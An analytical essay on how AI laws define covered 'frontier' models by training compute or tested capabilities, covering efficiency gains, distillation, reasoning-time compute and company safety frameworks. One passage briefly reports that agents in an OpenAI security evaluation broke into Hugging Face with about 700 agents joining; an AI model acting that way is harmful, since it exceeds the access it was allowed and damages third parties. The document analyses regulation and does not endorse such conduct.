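A developer might use 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the Commission's method. Under California's law it is at least 9 × 10²⁵, and whether the model is a frontier model depends on whether the operations used to generate the data also count. A regulator could argue that they do, either because generating the data was part of the "original training run" or because the list introduced by "shall include" is incomplete. The developer could reply that California's legislature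 would have mentioned synthetic data if it had wanted to count it, as the EU's did.

The laws also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. In the EU, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In this case, a company without the original figure would face a limit about four times lower, which is hard on the company because the original developer keeps that figure secret.

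California's SB 53 has no such fraction, and defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model with little compute therefore doesn't seem to become a frontier developer itself. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. As a share of that bill's main threshold, this is close to the EU's one-third.

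### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for either threshold. Both are also round numbers, and a threshold based on measured danger would probably be less round.

The timing suggests that the US drafters were targeting future models, while the EU drafters also meant to cover existing ones. When Biden signed his order in October 2023, no model on the market had used 10²⁶ operations in training. OpenAI's GPT-4 had used about 2.1 × 10²⁵, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, so the order's threshold was almost five times higher and could apply only to a later generation. That December, EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵, about half of GPT-4's total, so their category included the best-known model of the day from the start.

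This is an inference from timing, but it fits each text's purpose. The order called for companies to tell the government about powerful models they were planning, while the AI Act was meant to govern models Europeans were already using.

Better evidence supports the general idea that more compute goes with more capability. Epoch AI took models whose training compute is known, hid the figure and tried to estimate it from the models' scores on standard tests. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough to tell a 10²⁴ FLOP model from a 10²⁶ FLOP one, but not to sort models close to a threshold. When Epoch AI held back the whole Llama 3 family, it estimated from the 70-billion-parameter model's scores that training had used 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That was three times the real figure and put the model above the EU's threshold, when its actual training compute was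 below it.

Epoch AI did not use this method for "reasoning" models, which do much of their computing when they answer a question, because these models' scores may relate to training compute differently. Lawmakers who use compute to find dangerous models also assume that danger rises with general ability. The experiment did not test that assumption, because it measured only general ability.

### The case for using compute anyway

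Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what the developer has to do, including which safeguards the model needs. On this view, a threshold that catches some harmless models does little damage if the first duty is only to notify someone.

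They argue in part that a developer can estimate training compute early, because it has to reserve chips and electricity months ahead, whereas a model can't be tested until it exists. The European Commission relies on this, expecting developers to estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵. California's SB 53 similarly requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

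Defenders also argue that a large training run is hard to hide. Rijo (2026) calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake" in *Explaining frontier model*. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 H100 chips more than three weeks at half speed. The chip maker, the data centre's owner and the electricity company would know that the cluster existed, but not necessarily what it was computing. An inspector would need the developer's records to tell one large training run from several smaller ones.

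A regulator with the power to inspect those records can verify a model's training compute, but journalists and researchers mostly have to trust the companies. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine. Eight have no figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider could not tell whether that model met California's definition.

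The third argument is that a compute threshold spares small developers, because few companies can spend $100 million on one training run. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly describes the bill's targets as the developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". Schwab and colleagues report that, by outside estimates, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere were both below 10²⁶ in July 2026. However, Epoch AI puts Mistral Large 2, from 2024, at 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's lower threshold.

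California's legislature states in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may require another law. Exempting them is reasonable only while dangerous abilities remain expensive to produce.

### How many models are above each line

According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. In June 2025 it counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure Rijo was still citing in October 2026. The true number was probably higher even in June 2025, because Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models.

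Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶. In 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that "only a handful" had passed that line, but this was a summary, not a count. A reliable count is difficult because companies are silent about their newest models.

For its May 2025 projections, Epoch AI first estimated the largest training run of each future year from trends in hardware spending, operations per dollar and the length of training runs. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below that maximum in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counted how many would exceed a given threshold. The middle scenario assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. In the low scenario, investment levels off after disappointing progress, and in the high scenario, a single computing cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

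| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The middle scenario projected about ten such models by the start of 2026, so if "a handful" is right, growth has been closer to the low scenario. But the comparison is weak, because companies may have trained models above the threshold without disclosing it. The projections also cover only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many users. They count all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have a longer list.

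*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Even the lower figure is about three times the June 2025 count.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. By 2030, in Epoch AI's middle scenario, 10²⁶ FLOP would be about average for a notable model. If the law's purpose is to watch the frontier, that threshold is far too low, and an office with staff for ten models could not examine 235 with the same care. But a law aimed at dangerous abilities may be right to cover that many, because a model does not become safer when others overtake it. One that could help someone attack a power grid in 2025 can probably still do so in 2030, unless the grid's defences have improved.

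## How models become capable without crossing a compute threshold

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used far less. The models below 10²⁶ FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If so, some of the most capable models of 2026 may not be "frontier models" as California, New York and Illinois define the term.

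Developers can achieve this by getting more ability out of each training operation, or by relying on operations that the law does not count.

### Better algorithms and data

A developer can reach the same test scores with fewer operations by finding a better network design or removing low-quality training data. The standard estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.

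More recent estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training done after pre-training. For each level of ability, it measures how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach that level fell. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. Its forecast for the next year was about 20-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still cited a range of threefold to 60-fold.

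If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ after log 10 ÷ log r years:

| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 20× | MIRI's forecast | 9 months |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months |

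Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, another developer could have matched Grok-3 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP by about October 2025, and with less than 10²⁵ by about October 2026.

These rates are rough. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers fit lines through only a few models. Published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one careless calculation would give 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Epoch AI has more confidence in the overall pattern and in individual comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that the compute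 required falls two- to fivefold a year.

Some of this progress may depend on using more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help mainly at large scale: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper reaches its estimate of a total gain of more than 20,000-fold only by extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸.

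If this is right, someone training a model on a few chips gains much less from these advances than a large company. But that does little to keep a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP effective, because a developer using 10²⁵ FLOP is also working at a very large scale. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data seems to explain more easily than scale.

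### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student needs fewer examples because the teacher's answers are cleaner and more relevant than ordinary web text. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could use a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a student with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio for a modern model could be quite different.

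The European Commission leaves the teacher's own training out of the student's total, and the state definitions do not mention it.

A developer can also shrink a model directly, by deleting parameters that matter little or by storing them with fewer digits. The Center for Data Innovation lists these methods alongside distillation. A regulator can more easily argue that a law covers a model shrunk this way, because it still contains parameters from the original training run. A distilled model can have entirely new parameters from a new run that used much less compute, so a law probably has to mention such models explicitly to cover them.

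### Reinforcement learning, and the step down from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

Reinforcement learning counts towards the legal compute totals, but it can add a great deal of ability for few operations. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as all later stages combined for most language models. In about September 2024, developers made the later stages far more productive by training models to reason through problems, which cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training matches one that previously needed $200 million of pre-training and the same later training. Epoch AI estimated the tenfold reduction from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

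Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points to the same effect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was discussing pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A lower loss is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

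| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3 on the index. GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, so the 15.5-point gap between them must come from something done after pre-training. Some of it probably comes from o1's longer reasoning when it answers, which is the next route discussed.

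OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. No earlier numbered GPT model had used less than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept increasing compute at its usual rate. Epoch AI's explanation for the drop is that OpenAI needed more experiments and time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, while competitors were already ahead of OpenAI at coding.

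OpenAI's total use of computing probably went up, because it was running more experiments. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research computing would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Under a law that covers only the computing that goes into the finished model, the amount counted would still have fallen that year.

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon be a large part of the total. GPT-6 would then probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 do not settle whether the fall was temporary. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about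 seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Either more compute or better use of the same amount could cause that.

### DeepSeek, and New York's distillation clause

The Chinese company DeepSeek brought the problem to lawmakers' attention with two models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's threshold.

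DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and put the cost at $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The company said this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the training of R1, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, about 5% of the figure for V3.

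The $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out failed experiments, so comparing it with an American company's whole research budget is misleading. Comparing V3's operations with a legal threshold is fairer, because the thresholds leave out failed experiments too. By that measure, V3 and R1 were far below the threshold, even though R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

*GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* argues that people overreacted to R1, since it was a "pure fast follow" and DeepSeek had skipped safety testing and other steps. That is a good reason for investors to worry less about DeepSeek overtaking everyone, but it should reassure a safety regulator much less, because a regulator would most want its rules to cover a company that copies an ability cheaply and skips the tests.

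The European Commission still kept its threshold at 10²⁵ in guidelines issued in July 2025, and California adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ that September. Under the EU's rules, V3 would count as a general-purpose model, and its provider would have only basic duties unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. California's frontier law does not treat V3 as a frontier model.

New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models as well as those above the compute threshold, so a developer could not have avoided the act by training a model below the threshold on the outputs of a covered model. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments removed the coverage of distilled models by replacing New York's definition with California's.

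The change made the states' laws uniform, which is convenient for companies, but it is little evidence of whether the clause would have worked. Enforcing it would have been hard. A regulator would have had to prove which model was the teacher, and the student's developer might have collected the answers secretly through an ordinary customer account. AI-written text is also all over the web, so a model can learn from a stronger one without its developer having planned it, and a court would have needed a way to distinguish this from deliberate copying. Still, the laws now exclude the cheapest way to reproduce a frontier model's abilities unless the copy itself takes more than 10²⁶ operations.

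### Longer reasoning, better tools and many copies

A trained model can do better if it spends longer on each question, writing out intermediate steps, checking them, and sometimes trying several approaches before answering. Generating each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. A model of V3's size therefore needs about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, less than a hundred-millionth of what its training took. None of this computation counts toward the training total, however many questions people ask.

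A model can score much higher when it uses more computing to answer. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the first version of its grid puzzles. The model scored 75.7%, and then 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computing. That much computing is expensive, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that a single evaluation of a leading model can cost thousands of dollars. But the cost of getting a given score has dropped by about 47% every quarter since 2023, according to *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of Nathan Benaich's annual report. At that rate, an answer that costs $1,000 this year will cost about $80 next year.

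Changes to the software around a model can also make it more capable. Benaich's report describes a test that varied the tools, background information and feedback given to GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, without changing its parameters. Its score on 100 software-repair problems rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. Its score on security tasks also varied widely with the setup. A customer can make changes like these long after the developer has finished counting operations toward a compute threshold.

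People can also run many copies of a model at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running if they use cheap models. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. That many agents can do far more work than one, but only if they can divide it up. A July 2026 study by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, suggests that the difficulty of splitting, coordinating and recombining tasks could limit even millions of virtual researchers.

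Multiplying the figures for all these routes together would count some gains more than once. MIRI's estimate already includes distillation and reinforcement learning, and a model usually needs reinforcement learning before longer reasoning helps it much.

### Deliberate avoidance

A company could avoid a compute-based law in several ways. It could stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and let the model reason for longer when answering. In the EU, it could distil from a teacher model whose training compute does not count toward the threshold, or publish its synthetic data, because the European Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible data.

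The EU's rules on genetically modified crops are a warning because they led seed producers to replace recombinant DNA technology with chemicals and radiation. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting crops may be at least as risky for food safety and the environment as the ones the law restricts. They call such results "perverse innovations", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Dan Burk.

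Breeders were irradiating seeds decades before the EU adopted its first rules on genetically modified organisms in 1990. Legislators deliberately exempted the older methods because of their long record of use, and the exemption gave breeders a reason to prefer them.

The parallel holds here because companies would have reason to use distillation and reinforcement learning even without a law, since these methods save money and small models are cheaper to run. A training total just under 10²⁶ operations is therefore poor evidence that a company was trying to avoid the threshold, and a rule against intentional avoidance would be hard to enforce.

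OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pre-training loss, and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan replied that such limits would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A compute threshold is less prone to this problem because reinforcement learning counts towards the total, but it still favours the methods that give the most capability per operation, whether or not they are the safest.

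### Leaders and followers

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the general case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that governments were using compute to measure how likely a model is to cause harm, even though the relationship between the two is very uncertain and changes quickly. She also thought that governments using thresholds overestimated how well anyone can predict which skills will appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail.

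Her point about change has held up well, since the same number of operations now produces a much more capable model than it did in 2024. Her point about prediction holds for particular skills, but less well for general ability. Epoch AI could usually estimate a model's training compute from its test scores to within a factor of two or three, though its method did not cover reasoning models.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that any fixed number will go out of date. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but still prefer compute as the main trigger, partly because tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Lennart Heim and others argue that better algorithms also help the richest developers, who use them to go further, so the first model to reach a new ability will still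 tend to be one of the largest. A threshold can then catch that model even if it misses later ones that reach the same ability with less compute.

Recent releases only partly support this reply. GPT-4.5 was one of the largest models of its time, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI thought it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was also very large but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. GPT-5 set a new standard in August 2025 with less compute than GPT-4.5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Three times GPT-4's estimated total is about 6 × 10²⁵, so most of the leading models in that period would have fallen below California's threshold, though probably above the EU's.

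McCandlish's statement suggests that much the same was true in 2026. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, his figure includes reinforcement learning. The post calls this really bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶. If they did, the best model may still be above that threshold, while other models that advanced the frontier are below it.

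The leading model does not always use the most compute, but it still seems to use a lot. That is enough to justify a threshold if legislators set it well below the largest training runs, as the EU did, and keep lowering it. However, a lower threshold covers more developers each year, many of whom pose little danger. *The Closing Window* points out that lowering the threshold would stop working if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, because governments could no longer control such models by watching computing clusters.

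The less time later models take to match the first one, the more it matters that a compute threshold misses them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that any frontier ability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A threshold that covers only the first model still gives a government that long to learn about the ability and prepare. That may be enough time to fix the most important software flaws the model can find, but it is much too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine against every virus that a later, unregulated model might help someone make.

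## Definitions based on tested or listed capabilities

A law can cover dangerous models that took little compute to train if coverage depends on what a model can do, but somebody then has to design a test. Suppose a government fears that AI will help people attack the power grid. To write a capability threshold, it has to:

1. Name the harm, in this case a blackout that hackers cause with a model's help.
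2. Choose an ability that would enable the harm, such as finding unknown flaws in software and breaking in through them.
3. Build a test. Evaluators might set up 100 simulated control systems, each with a hidden flaw, and count how many the model can break into.
4. Set a pass mark, say 30 systems without human help.
5. Decide who runs the test and when. The developer knows the model best but benefits from a low score. Testing before release leaves time to act, but customers may later give the model better tools.

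A test score is still a proxy for danger. The model might break into 40 simulated systems but fail against a real grid, whose operators would notice the attack. Or it might break into only 20 but be very good at persuading engineers to reveal their passwords, which nobody thought to test. Even so, the score is a much more direct measure of danger than a count of operations, and it doesn't depend on whether the ability came from a large training run or from copying another model's answers.

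### The EU's "high-impact capabilities"

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is only a presumption about a model's capabilities. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

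The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with each other and sets no threshold for danger, so a model could lose its high-impact status without becoming any safer. Read literally, the definition might cover only the best model, so the Commission has to decide how far behind a model can be and still count. The recital adds that benchmarks should be strong predictors of systemic risk, but it does not specify which ones to use.

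Particular dangers come in only after the Act covers a model. Its developer must then assess systemic risks, and can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, list the four risks that the Code identifies:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
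- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control over the AI itself

When the Commission designates a model by its own decision, it has to consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduce the text, which covers:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy that training took
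- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Most items on this list don't involve tests, and the annex doesn't weight them. The Commission could therefore designate a mediocre model that is widely used in Europe. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives one reason to do so: a biased model can harm a whole society if enough people rely on it, even if it is not among the most capable models.

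A developer might use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on a stronger model's answers and find that the new model matches the leading ones. The compute presumption doesn't apply, but the general condition about high-impact capabilities does. Under Article 52 in the European Commission's text, the developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks. The article doesn't specify a benchmark or a score, so the developer could plausibly reply that it didn't know the model qualified. The Commission can still designate the model if it finds out about it.

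A developer that notifies the Commission can argue in the same notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and needs reasons that have arisen since the decision. Because the definition is relative, one such reason could be that several better models have come out.

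One unofficial web page reports that in May 2026 the Commission classified a model on its capabilities alone. There seems to be no official confirmation, so it would be unwise to treat the classification as a precedent. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a real designation should eventually appear there.

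### Tests the Commission could adopt

The Act leaves the Commission to find suitable tests, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts for help. The centre released six studies in October 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The studies are advisory, and the Commission has not adopted their conclusions.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, worked on the lower boundary, between general-purpose models and the rest. They began with 14 cognitive abilities and cut them to four domains so that testing would be less of a burden:

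- attention and search
- comprehension and composing coherent expression
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

In Burden and colleagues' method, annotators rate how much each test question demands of each ability. A model's level in a domain depends on how demanding the questions can get before it starts to fail. Comparing models' performance with people's gives some meaning to the Act's word "competently", and a formula combines the four domains into one measure of generality. The researchers tried several formulas and cut-offs and found, much as with the scores for AGI, that the choice affects which models qualify. They didn't recommend a particular cut-off.

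An evaluator using this method could exclude a huge speech-transcription model based on its results, whereas the Commission's current criterion of 10²³ FLOP needs a special exception to do so. But the method is a lot of work for a small company that only wants to know whether it must give the Commission documents, and compute is probably a good enough criterion for that purpose.

At the upper boundary a mistake is more serious, because it affects whether anyone has to assess the model for systemic risk. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would give each model the same basket of existing benchmarks. Their suggested basket has six:

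| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects |
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard science questions |
| MATH-level-5 | Difficult competition mathematics |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs |
| SWE-bench Verified (part) | Repairing real software |
| MLE-bench (part) | Machine-learning engineering |

Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, uses this pattern to replace a long list of scores with a few combined ones that keep most of the differences between models. In earlier work that Hobbhahn and colleagues cite, three combined scores accounted for 97% of the variation. The technique also produces a weight for each benchmark.

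As an invented example of the comparison, suppose there are only two tests, knowledge with a weight of 0.6 and coding with a weight of 0.4. A reference model that scores 70 on knowledge and 90 on coding gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 90 = 78. A new model that scores 80 on both gets 80 and counts as having high-impact capabilities. One that scores 60 on knowledge and 100 on coding gets 76 and does not. Evaluators can save effort by skipping the remaining benchmarks for a model that does badly on individual ones.

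Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model in their worked example, which covered the first four benchmarks and more than 30 models. They left the actual choice of reference model, which is largely political, to the enforcement authority. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so if the authority still used it at the end of 2026, the law would cover many models that are far from "the most advanced". If the authority always used the newest leading model, the law might cover only two or three companies.

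The basket contains no test of whether a model can attack a computer network or help make a weapon. This omission fits the Act's definition, which concerns general capability, but it leaves unclear how well a high score predicts systemic risk. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues propose a "dual trigger" that combines a capability test with safety benchmarks for particular dangers. Evaluators would run the expensive safety tests only on models that pass the capability threshold or that their developers intend for high-risk fields. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but many of the safety benchmarks it needs are still under development.

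### The classified US benchmark

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), defines the models it covers by one danger, cyber attack. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention training compute and doesn't use a model's generality as a criterion. Under its text, a model that was poor at hacking would stay below the threshold even if it could explain how to make a biological weapon.

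The order also provides for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their software before attackers have the same model. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

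Officials finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on White House meetings said that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". If this account is accurate, the framework could cover biological weapons risks, which the order leaves out, but unlike the order, it excludes openly released models regardless of their hacking ability.

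The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of them. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The index suggests that officials have used the framework, but it doesn't identify the models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director declined to name the companies taking part.

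Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner points out that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Both events came before the framework was complete, so they don't show how it works, but they give a company a strong reason to cooperate if the NSA designates its model.

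### Capability levels in company frameworks

Several AI companies have set their own capability thresholds. Test results determine which safeguards a model needs, and the company may have to stop if it can't provide them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the shared pattern. The companies typically test a model during training, before release and again afterwards, and they aim to bring out its full capabilities.

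The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it could open entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

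Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" for dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. The company sets an alert threshold below the critical level to give staff time to prepare. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In May 2025, it had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. A legislature could copy this approach by treating an unclear result as reaching the threshold, which would give developers a reason to pay for better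 tests.

These frameworks describe dangers in more detail than any of the statutes do. Their weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the framework afterwards, perhaps when a competitor is about to release something. Outside oversight can reduce this problem. METR found that the companies intended to explore such oversight, which is weaker than committing to it.

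### Statutes that list harms

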